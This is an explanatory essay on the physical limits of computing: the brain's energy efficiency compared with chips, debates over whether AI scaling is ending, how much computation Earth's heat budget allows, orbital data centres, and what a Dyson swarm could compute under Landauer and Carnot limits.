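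To estimate the energy needed to combine signals, Cannell treats a synapse as an analogue device that multiplies two numbers. Its precision depends on how many charged particles take part, because random fluctuations matter less as the number grows. Precision equivalent to 8 bits takes about 100,000 particles and around 6,000 electronvolts. All the synapses together would then need another 0.1 to 1 watt. The brain's actual consumption, which he puts at 10 watts, is not far above the total.

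The user DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that none of these minimums follows from thermodynamics. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but a machine can recover that energy when it erases the bit. Multiplication doesn't have to be analogue. The minimum energy released by a digital multiplier that erased both of its 8-bit inputs would be less than 0.32 electronvolts, almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit has no minimum energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

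Cannell answered that he meant only conventional, irreversible computers, which include the brain, and agreed that he should say so more consistently.

Cannell's model of wires also conflicts with figures for a real cable. In 2023 he helped fund a prize for the best technical criticism, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) describes the winning entries. The user spxtr considered 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable. With one watt of signal going in, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits per second. At that rate, the loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure.

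A thick cable would not fit on a chip, but Cannell had presented his figure as a minimum for any ordinary metal wire. Steven Byrnes, another winner, explained that the tile model is wrong because the parts of a short wire never hold different bits. When the voltage at one end rises gradually, the whole wire rises with it almost at once, so no states merge and the Landauer limit does not apply along the wire. The ordinary formula for capacitance gives about the same energy without any tiles, although Cannell thought his model's match with real chips could hardly be a coincidence. The contest's organiser, who had once given a talk in support of Cannell's view, became much more sceptical and judged the tile model likely invalid.

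The claim about conventional computers is harder to dismiss. Ho and colleagues' efficiency ceiling works out to about 5,300 electronvolts per 8-bit FLOP, surprisingly close to Cannell's 6,000 for a synapse, although it comes from quite different assumptions. The brain uses far more, about 125,000 electronvolts per FLOP at 20 watts and 10^15 FLOP/s.

| System | 8-bit FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Data centre of Rubin chips | 7 × 10^12 |
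| Rubin chip | 1 × 10^13 |
| Brain, at one brain-equivalent | 5 × 10^13 |
| Ceiling of Ho and colleagues | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| Limit of Davidson and colleagues | 3 × 10^19 |

On these central estimates, conventional chips could eventually become about 24 times as efficient as the brain. If the brain performs 10^17 FLOP/s, however, it would already be more efficient than conventional chips can become. Cannell may therefore be roughly right about irreversible machines, but he is wrong if his claim is about what physics allows.

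Scientists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's investigation also disagreed. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and mentioned biological systems that move billions of molecules to communicate about five bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), Wolpert reasoned that an organ that uses so much energy has probably evolved to be very efficient. Both can be right, because evolution could have made the brain about as efficient as cells, blood and salt water allow and still left it using millions of times more energy than the Landauer limit.

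The supply of GPUs may limit AI before energy does. Cannell calculated that a neural network the size of the brain would need about 1,000 GPUs from 2021 to fit in memory. Those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies at once, with each copy using roughly a kilowatt, a hundred times the power of a brain. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, several readers pointed out that this would still be cheap. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, running a copy would use about $900 of electricity a year, far less than a worker's salary. Another reader compared brains to birds, which fly a long way on few calories, whereas aeroplanes use much more energy but are faster and run on cheap fuel. A commenter on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023) called GPU production by far the tightest constraint at the time.

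### Dettmers and Fu on the end of scaling

In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025), Tim Dettmers argued that physical constraints rule out both superintelligence and artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do everything people can. Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, is an expert on running AI models with low-precision numbers.

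He argues first that shrinking transistors makes calculation much more efficient but does not do the same for moving data, so adding arithmetic circuits to a chip does not make it faster if its memory cannot keep up. He says that GPUs stopped improving in performance per dollar around 2018, and that later gains came from one-time improvements such as special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, faster memory, and the move from 16-bit numbers to 8 and then 4 bits. He expected improvements in connecting chips into racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

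He combines this with a general claim that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. While GPUs improved exponentially, AI companies could make steady progress at a roughly steady cost. Without those improvements, the cost must grow exponentially, and he estimated that scaling had "maybe one, maybe two more years" left. He argues that a superintelligence would face the same diminishing returns, so it could not achieve runaway self-improvement. His definition of AGI also includes the ability to do physical work, and he expects data from the physical world to remain too expensive to train robots for most of that work.

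Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego and a vice president at Together AI, replied the same month. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), which summarises his essay, leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and models answering users often use less than 10 per cent. Better software could recover much of the unused capacity. He added that the models of 2025 were trained on older hardware and did not yet reflect clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

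Fu and Dettmers disagree less about the facts than about why chips' arithmetic capacity goes unused. If the cause is badly written programs, better ones could deliver the improvement Fu describes, but if the chips are waiting for memory, as Dettmers's argument implies, better programs will deliver only part of it. Even in the best case, a training run that uses 20 per cent of its chips' arithmetic capacity can gain at most fivefold.

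Data on hardware support part of Dettmers's case. Epoch AI found that the 16-bit performance of AI chips has grown by 36 per cent a year, with extra gains from new number formats. But chips also use more power. Rubin performs four times as many 16-bit FLOP/s as the H100, released four years earlier, but draws about 2.6 times the power, so it is only about 1.6 times as efficient at 16 bits. The gains are much larger at 8 and 4 bits, but Dettmers considers the gains from those formats a one-off, and his research found little benefit in going below 4 bits.

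The forecast about scaling has fared worse. Its one-year version has failed, because in December 2026, a year later, AI systems are still improving rapidly and companies are still building larger computers. The two-year version runs until the end of 2027. NVIDIA says its Rubin system is in full production, and lists a planned national installation in Japan with 27,500 of the chips. It also advertises up to ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a language model produces) per megawatt as its previous system, for one particular model. This is the manufacturer's own figure, but it combines gains in chips, memory, connections and software, which shows why arithmetic per joule alone is a poor guide to progress.

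By then the two men also agreed more on practical matters. In a debate on the MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), both said that AI agents had become useful enough to change how people work, and Dettmers advised listeners to use them or be left behind.

Dettmers's larger conclusion doesn't follow from physical limits. He argues that human intelligence has reached a limit because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to support a larger brain in her child. That may be true of people, but data centres don't have this constraint. The brain also shows that human-level thought is physically possible on 20 watts. His case against AGI therefore rests on economics, robotics, and how quickly returns diminish. The ceiling Ho and colleagues describe does limit one source of progress, but the brain's existence suggests that machines could exceed human ability before reaching it,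 at least if engineers can find the right software.

### Room for growth in software, chips and production

Better chips reduce the energy each FLOP takes, and better software can save more by reducing the number of FLOPs a task takes. For example, finding a name in a phone book of a million names takes about 20 steps if you start in the middle and keep halving the remaining pages, but half a million on average if you read from the first page. The Landauer limit restricts the energy of each step but not the choice of method.

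Davidson and colleagues therefore measure progress in effective compute, which multiplies the amount of computation by the efficiency of the software. An AI company that halves the FLOPs needed to train a given model has doubled its effective compute. They estimated the room for growth from three sources:

| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 (range 9 to 17) |
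| Chip technology | 2 with present designs, about 6 near the Landauer limit |
| Chip production | 5 with energy collected on Earth, 9 more with all the Sun's output |

Together these come to about 24 orders of magnitude with energy from Earth, or 33 with energy from the Sun. The figure for production is based on the assumptions that AI chips, which use 0.1–0.3 per cent of electricity, could increase their share a hundredfold, and that solar power could increase the energy supply about 3,000 times.

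The software estimate starts by comparing how efficiently people and AI models learn. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOPs in its first 30 years. Davidson and colleagues extended the trend from earlier models and assumed that training GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, would take 10^29 FLOPs. If each of those FLOPs is as useful as one in the brain, people learn 100,000 times more efficiently than the model, which leaves room for 5 orders of magnitude of improvement. They added 4 to 12 more because a learner could be more efficient than a person. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and human learning did not evolve to be as efficient as possible.

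This is the least certain number in the table, and its range spans 8 orders of magnitude, more than the margin for chips. Within Carlsmith's range for the brain, the starting point could be two orders of magnitude higher or lower. The training figure for GPT-6 was an extrapolation, and the 4 to 12 extra orders of magnitude came from an estimate that Davidson had not yet published. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. If evolution counts as part of the training, people are much less efficient learners than estimated.

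No known law of physics would correct such errors. Mathematicians have proved the minimum number of steps needed for a few precisely defined tasks, but nobody has defined general intelligence precisely enough for such a proof. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident in its conclusions than usual. At the threefold yearly gain that Genewein and colleagues report, 13 orders of magnitude would take about 27 years, with 19 years for the low end of the range and 36 for the high end.

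Effective compute measures how much more computation an older method would have needed to get the same result. An increase of thirteen orders of magnitude would not make a system ten trillion times more capable, and the same increase may bring a large gain in one task and almost none in another.

### Intelligence per joule

A measure of intelligence per joule would combine hardware and software, and several people have proposed partial versions. In 2025 Jon Saad-Falcon and colleagues introduced "intelligence per watt", which divides a model's accuracy on a set of questions by the power it draws. NVIDIA's tokens per megawatt is cruder because it counts the text a system produces regardless of quality. Cannell preferred to avoid the word "smarter" and to measure four things separately: operations per joule, size, speed, and the amount of data needed to learn a task.

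Such measures work well for comparing two systems on the same tasks. If two models each answer 80 per cent of a set of questions correctly, and one uses half the power of the other, it is twice as efficient at those questions. The measures can mislead when the systems differ in what they can do. A model that answers only easy questions on one watt can score higher per watt than a model that answers nearly all of them on ten, even if no number of copies of the first could solve a hard question. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100 per cent, so an easy test cannot show any improvement beyond that point.

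Joules per completed task avoids some of these problems. It gives a definite number whenever a system can do the task and somebody can check the result, and it includes the energy wasted on failed attempts. But it has to be calculated separately for each task, and it is undefined for a task that no system has completed.

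## What one planet could compute before it overheats

Heat removal is the first physical limit on computing on Earth. Nearly every joule a computer uses ends up as heat. The planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it must get warmer to radiate faster. If people accepted one extra watt of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, computers with the efficiency of early 2025 chips could perform about 5 × 10^27 FLOP/s, or five trillion brain-equivalents.

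The other limits are far less restrictive than heat. By Lloyd's estimate, a kilogram of ordinary matter could in principle perform 10^40 operations per second, so the Earth has plenty of matter to compute with. Signal delays across the planet slow work that must be done step by step, but they don't reduce the total amount of work the planet can do.

### The Earth's heat balance

Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculated how much a planet warms as its inhabitants use more energy. They start from the fact that a planet at a steady temperature loses as much energy as it receives:

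S(1 − A)/4 + Q = τσT⁴

S is the power of the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre. The Earth's surface has four times the area of the disc that intercepts sunlight, so the average is S/4. A is the albedo, the share of sunlight the planet reflects, about 0.3. Q is the waste heat per square metre. On the right, T is the surface temperature, σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10^-8), and τ is the fraction of the surface's radiation that escapes despite the greenhouse effect.

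With no waste heat, the Earth absorbs 238 watts per square metre and has an average surface temperature T₀ of 288 kelvins, or 15 °C. Waste heat raises this by

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1].

For small amounts of heat, this comes to about 0.3 kelvins per watt per square metre.

Humanity used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022. That averages 0.04 watts per square metre over the Earth's surface, enough to warm the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have added contribute 2.7 watts per square metre, nearly 70 times as much.

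The formula probably underestimates warming, because it leaves out changes in the climate that would add to it. Balbi and Lingam compared it with a detailed climate simulation of the heat that the continental United States and western Europe might release in 2100, about 1.2 watts per square metre. The formula gives 0.36 kelvins of warming, and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54.

### Growth at one per cent a year

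Balbi and Lingam consider two dangerous levels of warming. About 6 kelvins might be enough to make biodiversity collapse worldwide. At about 42 kelvins, the Earth could enter a "moist greenhouse" state, in which it loses much of its liquid water. By their formula, reaching the first level would take about 20 watts of waste heat per square metre and reaching the second about 170, or roughly 500 and 4,300 times today's waste heat.

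They conclude that if energy use grows by about 1 per cent a year, a planet like the Earth stops being habitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth, which for humanity they put at about 1800. Starting from today's energy use, growth of 1 per cent a year would warm the planet by 6 kelvins in about 630 years and by 42 kelvins in about 840. At 2 per cent, the average for the industrial era, the same warming would take about 315 and 420 years.

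More efficient technology would delay overheating only modestly. If people cut the waste heat from each unit of energy to a tenth, 1 per cent annual growth in energy use would cancel the gain in about 230 years.

Another of their results looks wrong. They estimate that a civilisation can use at most 3 × 10^14 to 10^15 watts without making its planet too hot for liquid water. Spread over the Earth, that is at most 2 watts per square metre, which by their own formula would warm the surface by only 0.6 kelvins. They may have measured the range of habitable sunlight in multiples of the Earth's sunlight and forgotten to convert it to watts, which would make the result about a thousand times too low. The figure of roughly 1,000 years doesn't depend on this estimate, because it also follows from the warming formula.

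*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) sets the limit much higher, at the "Kelvin limit" where waste heat brings the surface to 373 kelvins, the boiling point of water. Reaching that temperature would take about 430 watts of waste heat per square metre, according to Balbi and Lingam's formula. This limit is a poor guide to how much energy people could safely use, since a twentieth of that heat would cause 6 kelvins of warming.

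Energy use doesn't have to keep growing exponentially. Balbi and Lingam also discuss civilisations that stop growing or move their energy use into space. Another option is to reflect more sunlight, with particles in the atmosphere or shades in orbit. Each watt of sunlight kept out would offset about a watt of waste heat, but would leave less light for crops and solar panels.

### Power from sunlight

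*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes solar and wind power as thermodynamically safe because they only redirect energy already flowing through the Earth's surface and atmosphere. Fossil and nuclear fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed stored in them.

This is only partly true of solar power. A solar panel is usually darker than the ground it covers, so it absorbs some light that would otherwise have been reflected into space, and that energy becomes extra heat. In Balbi and Lingam's model, a perfectly black panel that replaces a surface of average albedo adds 0.3 joules of heat for every joule of sunlight it collects. With perfectly efficient panels, a given heat budget would therefore allow about 3.3 times as much power from sunlight as from fuel.

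Real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so a black panel absorbs five joules of sunlight for each joule of electricity, and 1.5 of those five joules are extra heat. A nuclear power station releases about three joules of heat for each joule of electricity, so solar power still adds less heat, but only by a factor of two. Panels over dark sea would add even less, because the water would have absorbed most of the light anyway.

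Solar power on Earth also has a fixed maximum of 1.7 × 10^17 watts, which is all the sunlight that reaches the planet. Collecting all of it with perfectly black panels would warm the surface by about 27 kelvins.

This affects Davidson and colleagues' assumption that solar power could increase the energy supply about 3,000 times, which would require collecting about a third of the sunlight that reaches the planet. Even with perfectly efficient panels, the extra heat would warm the surface by nearly 10 kelvins if the panels were black and the ground had average albedo. Their figure is the amount of energy available, and a civilisation that wanted to keep its climate would have to use much less.

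### A budget of one watt per square metre

One watt per square metre is a useful round figure for how much extra heat people might tolerate. It would cause about 0.3 kelvins of direct warming, and it comes to 5 × 10^14 watts over the whole Earth, about 25 times the energy that humanity uses now. The choice is a judgement about acceptable warming, and everything in this table is proportional to it:

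| Efficiency of the machines | FLOP/J | FLOP/s for the whole Earth | Brain-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips of early 2025 | 10^13 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Ceiling of Ho and colleagues for ordinary chips | 1.2 × 10^15 | 6 × 10^29 | 6 × 10^14 |
| Near the Landauer limit, by Davidson and colleagues | 3 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^34 | 1.5 × 10^19 |

The first row is equivalent to about 600 brains per person alive, and the last row to nearly two billion per person. If a brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the first row is equivalent to about six brains per person.

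The last row is the least certain, because it assumes far fewer bit erasures per FLOP than an ordinary multiplier makes. The limit on erasures is better established. At 300 kelvins, 5 × 10^14 watts allows at most 1.7 × 10^35 bit erasures per second, whatever the machines are made of. Reversible computers could perform more operations than that, but the heat they released would still count toward the 5 × 10^14 watts.

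The table also assumes that all the heat comes from the computers. If they ran on nuclear power, about two thirds of the heat would come from the power stations, and each figure would fall to about a third.

Zhu and Zhu suggest that AI could make room for its own energy use by cutting waste elsewhere. They give the example of planning better routes for the world's more than 40,000 large ships, which might take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. Such savings are worthwhile, but they can't make room for much more computing. Even eliminating all other human energy use would free only the 0.04 watts per square metre it now accounts for, or 4 per cent of the budget.

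### Data centres today

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of 55 gigawatts, or about 0.3 per cent of humanity's total energy use. Their consumption grew by 17 per cent during the year, and consumption by data centres built for AI grew by 50 per cent. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people are giving AI more and harder tasks.

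In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*). This is slightly above its earlier projection of 950, and either figure would mean that use about doubles in five years. The new projection belongs to the agency's Stated Policies Scenario. This scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force (Evans, 2026, *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*).

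The budget of 5 × 10^14 watts is about 9,000 times the power data centres used in 2025, so their use could double just over 13 times before reaching it. From the level projected for 2030, their use could double 12 times.

| If data-centre electricity use | Time to use up the budget, from 2025 |
|---|---|
| doubles every five years, roughly as projected to 2030 | about 66 years |
| grows by 17 per cent a year, as in 2025 | about 58 years |
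| grows by 50 per cent a year, as AI data centres did in 2025 | about 22 years |

None of these scenarios is a forecast. Even the slowest would require data centres to use as much energy by the late 2060s as all of humanity uses today.

Zhu and Zhu argue that if computation keeps growing exponentially, heat will be AI's main bottleneck "in the coming decades", though they don't calculate how much heat the planet can take. The last row of the table shows that their forecast is possible, but only if very fast growth continues for two decades. In 2030 the heat from data centres would warm the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree.

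The carbon dioxide from data centres matters sooner than their waste heat. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports that natural gas is expected to supply about 60 per cent of the electricity for large American data centres by 2030, and coal nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China.

Equipment is now the main constraint on data centres. The International Energy Agency mentions slow grid connections and shortages of gas turbines and fast memory. But heat is already a local problem. By 2027, a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and all of it has to leave the rack as heat.

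### Data centres in orbit

Since 2025 several companies have proposed putting data centres in orbit, where solar panels can get nearly constant sunlight and need no connection to a grid. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) describe Google's plan, Project Suncatcher, in which satellites carrying Google's AI chips would fly close together and exchange data by laser. Their example is a cluster of 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre.

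*The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists other plans. SpaceX has filed with the US communications regulator for one million satellites, and its filing mentions 100 gigawatts of AI computing capacity a year. Blue Origin has filed for 51,600 satellites. Google proposes its first launches as early as 2027, and the Chinese company Adaspace is working on similar ideas.

A satellite has no air or water around it to carry heat away, so it must radiate all its heat. A surface of area A at temperature T radiates at most AσT⁴ watts. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) assumes a radiator temperature of 370 kelvins (97 °C), because Elon Musk has said that GPUs are designed to run at that temperature. Each square metre then radiates about 1,060 watts, so one megawatt needs about 940 square metres of radiating surface, or a 470-square-metre panel that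 radiates from both sides.

That is the minimum area at 370 kelvins, because it ignores the sunlight and the heat from the Earth that the radiator absorbs. A cooler radiator has to be larger. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a radiator on the back of the solar panels, with the chips in between. The radiator would run at 20 to 30 °C and shed 370 watts per square metre, so shedding a megawatt would take 2,700 square metres.

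Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, estimates that one megawatt of computing in orbit would need 2,500 square metres of radiator and more than twice that area of solar panels, 5,640 square metres. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) points out that a satellite's ability to shed heat changes as it moves in and out of the Earth's shadow, so its software would have to schedule heavy work around its orbit.

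Cost is a bigger obstacle than radiator area. Turyshev considers a satellite that weighs about 40 kilograms per kilowatt of computing. To compete with a data centre on the ground, it could cost at most $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch. The public price of a dedicated launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9 is already 3.4 to 13.5 times that limit, before the cost of building the satellite. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that launch prices may fall to $200 per kilogram or less by the mid-2030s. At $200, Turyshev's limit would leave $50 to $800 per kilogram for building the satellite. He expects orbital computing to make sense first for data that originates in space, such as satellite images.

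Putting data centres in orbit would ease the limit on heat. Zhu and Zhu warn that a data centre must run long enough to make up for the heat of its own launch, but this would take only about six months for a satellite weighing 40 kilograms per kilowatt, since a Falcon 9 burns fuel worth roughly 4 × 10^8 joules for each kilogram it delivers to low orbit. Some of the satellite's heat would still reach the ground, because the Earth fills about 30 per cent of the sky from 600 kilometres up. Pointing the radiators away from the planet would avoid most of this.

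Moving the whole budget of 5 × 10^14 watts into orbit would require about 240,000 square kilometres of two-sided radiators at 370 kelvins, roughly the area of the United Kingdom. At Turyshev's 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the satellites would weigh about 20 billion tonnes.

### A whole planet as a computer

Some estimates of what a planet could compute are far higher than these. Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) quotes 10^42 operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. That figure is for a different kind of machine, an uninhabited planet whose matter has been turned into a computer.

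Bostrom took the number from a manuscript by Robert Bradbury, who estimated it for "Matrioshka brains", nested shells of computers around a star. Such a machine may have the mass of a planet, but it runs on a star's power and radiates its heat from an area vastly larger than a planet's surface.

A planet that stayed in one piece could not perform 10^42 operations per second. At Bradbury's 10^-16 joules per operation, that rate would release 10^26 watts of heat. To radiate that much, a planet the size of Earth would need a surface temperature of about 43,000 kelvins, more than seven times the Sun's. Even one the size of Jupiter would need about 13,000 kelvins.

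Suppose instead that the Earth became a solid computer with its surface at 370 kelvins. If it absorbed no sunlight, it could radiate 5.4 × 10^17 watts, enough for about 5 × 10^33 operations per second with Bradbury's devices. Bostrom's figure is 200 million times higher. The planet's power would have to come from something like fusion, and pumps would have to carry heat to the surface from as deep as 6,400 kilometres.

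Giving up all life on Earth would increase the heat budget only about a thousandfold over one watt per square metre. The extra mass available for the machine would increase memory more. At one bit per atom, the Earth could store about 10^50 bits, but heat would limit how often the machine could erase them.

A machine made of these devices would need about 430 million times the Earth's surface area to perform 10^42 operations per second at room temperature. A single sphere with that area, built around a star, would be almost as wide as the Earth's orbit.

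## What all of a star's energy could compute

Computers that captured all of the Sun's light at the Earth's distance from it could erase at most about 1.3 × 10^47 bits per second, some 740 billion times as many as computers on Earth could erase on a heat budget of one watt per square metre of the planet's surface. Heat still limits them, because they must radiate the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, back into space. A larger surface can radiate this heat at a lower temperature, where each erasure takes less energy, but a swarm of computers 100 times as wide would need 10,000 times as much material and would be only a little over ten times as fast.

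### Dyson swarms and Matrioshka brains

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a technological species might eventually surround its star with structures that use all of its light. *IRAS-based whole-sky upper limit on Dyson Spheres* (2008) quotes his description of a "loose collection or swarm of objects traveling on independent orbits". This arrangement is called a Dyson swarm. Illustrations often show a solid shell instead, which would be unstable.

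A swarm can grow without a master plan. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, compares its growth to a forest slowly closing its canopy. A swarm that captures 1 per cent of the star's light already has 1 per cent of its power. Humanity has put very roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into orbit around the Earth, enough to block about 10^-19 of the Sun's light.

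Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, proposed turning the whole swarm into a computer. He named the design, a set of nested shells of computers, a Matrioshka brain after the Russian dolls. Futurists at the time were discussing "Jupiter brains", single computers the size of a giant planet. Bradbury argued that a Jupiter brain could not use a star's full output without melting, and that it would waste most of its energy pumping coolant.

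The innermost shell captures starlight, computes with it and gives off the energy as infrared light. Each further shell is larger and cooler, and runs on the infrared light from the shell inside it. The outer shells can reuse the energy because all of it leaves the first shell as heat, and an engine can extract work from heat if it has somewhere colder to send it. Bradbury estimated that a single shell would use about 30 per cent of a star's energy and a nested design 80 to 90 per cent. He thought the result would have at least 10^15 times the thinking capacity of the human population.

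Each shell would be made of materials suited to its temperature, such as titanium carbide near the star and ordinary silicon further out. According to *Reversible computing & MBrains*, a message from the same discussions, each shell would orbit as close to the star as it could without melting, to keep signal delays short.

### Why the swarm cannot run at 2.7 kelvins

The simplest way to estimate what a swarm could compute is to divide the Sun's output by the Landauer limit. Space is filled with radiation left over from the Big Bang, the cosmic microwave background, at a temperature of 2.7 kelvins. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes 2.6 × 10^-23 joules, so the Sun's output could power 1.5 × 10^49 erasures per second.

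The swarm could not stay that cold, although the arithmetic is right. At 4 kelvins a square metre gives off about 15 millionths of a watt. A sphere radiating the Sun's output at that temperature would need a radius nearly 10,000 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, or about 0.15 light years. At 2.7 kelvins no sphere is large enough, because it would absorb as much heat from the background as it gave off.

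The Sun's planets don't contain enough material for the 4-kelvin sphere either. In an earlier paper, *Dyson Spheres* (2020), Wright calculated that the pressure of sunlight would blow away a shell lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre. Even at that weight, the sphere would have about 11 times the mass of Jupiter, or roughly eight times the mass of all the planets combined.

Gurses points out that the temperature that matters is the one at which a civilisation finally gets rid of its heat, so refrigeration doesn't solve the problem.

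### Wright's formula

Wright found the maximum rate by keeping accounts of energy and entropy for a swarm at a distance R from its star. The star has a luminosity L (its total power), a surface temperature T* and a radius R*. The calculation has four steps:

1. The swarm cannot store much energy, so it must radiate as much as it receives. This fixes its temperature at T = T* × √(R*/R).
2. The starlight brings in entropy at a rate of (4/3)L/T*. The factor of 4/3 arises because light exerts pressure as well as carrying energy.
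3. The heat radiated by the swarm carries entropy away at a rate of (4/3)L/T. This is more than came in, because the swarm is cooler than the star.
4. The difference is the most entropy that the computers can add. Each erased bit adds k ln 2.

Dividing the difference by k ln 2 gives

rate = (4/3) × (L / kT ln 2) × (1 − T/T*).

The last factor is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that any engine running between two temperatures can turn into work. *Slysh haloes* (2026), a paper on the waste heat of cold computers, credits V. Slysh with applying it to this problem in 1985.

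The Sun's surface is at 5,772 kelvins, and the Earth is 215 solar radii from the Sun's centre. A swarm at that distance would be at 5,772/√215, or 394 kelvins (121 °C). The Earth is cooler because it radiates from its whole surface, while Wright's collectors radiate only outwards. At 394 kelvins, L/(kT ln 2) is 1.02 × 10^47 per second. Multiplying by 4/3 and by a Carnot efficiency of 0.93 gives 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second.

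This is an upper limit for ideal machines. Wright assumes optical circulators, devices that pass light in only one direction, so that the collectors don't send heat back towards the star. He also considers engines that run at full power, which are less efficient than ideal engines that run infinitely slowly. They reduce the rate at the Earth's distance by only about a fifth, to 1.0 × 10^47. The result depends far more on whether the computers can work at the Landauer limit than on how efficient the engines are. Chips from early 2025 miss that limit by a factor of roughly 3,000 to 300,000.

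An ordinary 8-bit multiplier makes between 120 and 12,000 erasures per FLOP, so 1.3 × 10^47 erasures per second would support between 10^43 and 10^45 FLOP/s. At the efficiency of chips from early 2025, the Sun's output would support 3.8 × 10^39 FLOP/s, or nearly 500 trillion brain-equivalents for each person alive. If the estimate for one brain-equivalent is about right, Bradbury's claim about thinking capacity would hold with little more than today's efficiency. Today's chips run at up to about 370 kelvins, so a swarm of them would have to orbit slightly farther from the Sun than the Earth does.

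### Poor returns from size

Well away from the star, the rate grows with the square root of the swarm's radius, while the swarm's area grows with the square of the radius. If every square metre has the same mass, the rate therefore grows with the fourth root of the swarm's total mass, so doubling the mass makes the swarm about 19 per cent faster. The table applies Wright's formula at several distances in astronomical units (1 AU is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

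| Distance from the Sun (AU) | Temperature (kelvins) | Bit erasures per second | Material, compared with 1 AU | Time for light to cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.017 | 3,000 | 8.5 × 10^45 | 0.0003 | 17 seconds |
| 0.39 (Mercury's orbit) | 633 | 7.5 × 10^46 | 0.15 | 6.4 minutes |
| 1 (the Earth's orbit) | 394 | 1.3 × 10^47 | 1 | 17 minutes |
| 100 | 39 | 1.3 × 10^48 | 10,000 | 28 hours |
| 9,700 | 4 | 1.3 × 10^49 | 94 million | 112 days |

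The swarm at 0.017 AU performs about 7 per cent as many erasures as the one at 1 AU, but it uses only 0.03 per cent of the material, so it performs about 230 times as many per kilogram. *In Search of Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence Through Dyson Sphere-like structures* (2024) takes this swarm's temperature, 3,000 kelvins, as the point beyond which realistic solids would melt. Nobody knows how to build a computer that works at that temperature, but a swarm at 1,000 kelvins would still perform about 14 times as many erasures per kilogram as the one at 1 AU, which is at 394 kelvins.

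Wright concludes that a builder with little material should place it as close to the star as the machines can withstand. Closer collectors receive more light, which outweighs their loss of efficiency until they are nearly as hot as the star. Expanding the swarm makes sense only once it intercepts most of the light.

Satellites also shade each other. If they follow random orbits and their total area equals that of the sphere around the star, they capture only 63 per cent of the light. Twice the area captures 86 per cent. Wright found that the best swarm for computing is about 70 per cent as wide as a complete shell made from the same material, because the benefit of being closer to the star outweighs a good deal of shading.

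### Why nesting gains little

Nested shells offer no advantage to computers that work at the Landauer limit. Suppose a second shell is added at 0.1 AU from the Sun, inside the one at 1 AU. Its temperature is 1,245 kelvins and it performs 3.4 × 10^46 erasures per second. The outer shell now receives infrared light at 1,245 kelvins instead of sunlight at 5,772, so it can perform only 9.3 × 10^46 erasures per second. The total is 1.3 × 10^47, the same as for the outer shell alone.

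The totals match because the number of erasures depends only on how much the light's entropy increases between the star and the outermost surface. An inner shell can perform some of the erasures, but that leaves correspondingly fewer for the shell outside it. With imperfect engines, nesting lowers the total, because each shell adds its own losses. If the engines in this example run at full power, two shells perform 18 per cent fewer erasures than one.

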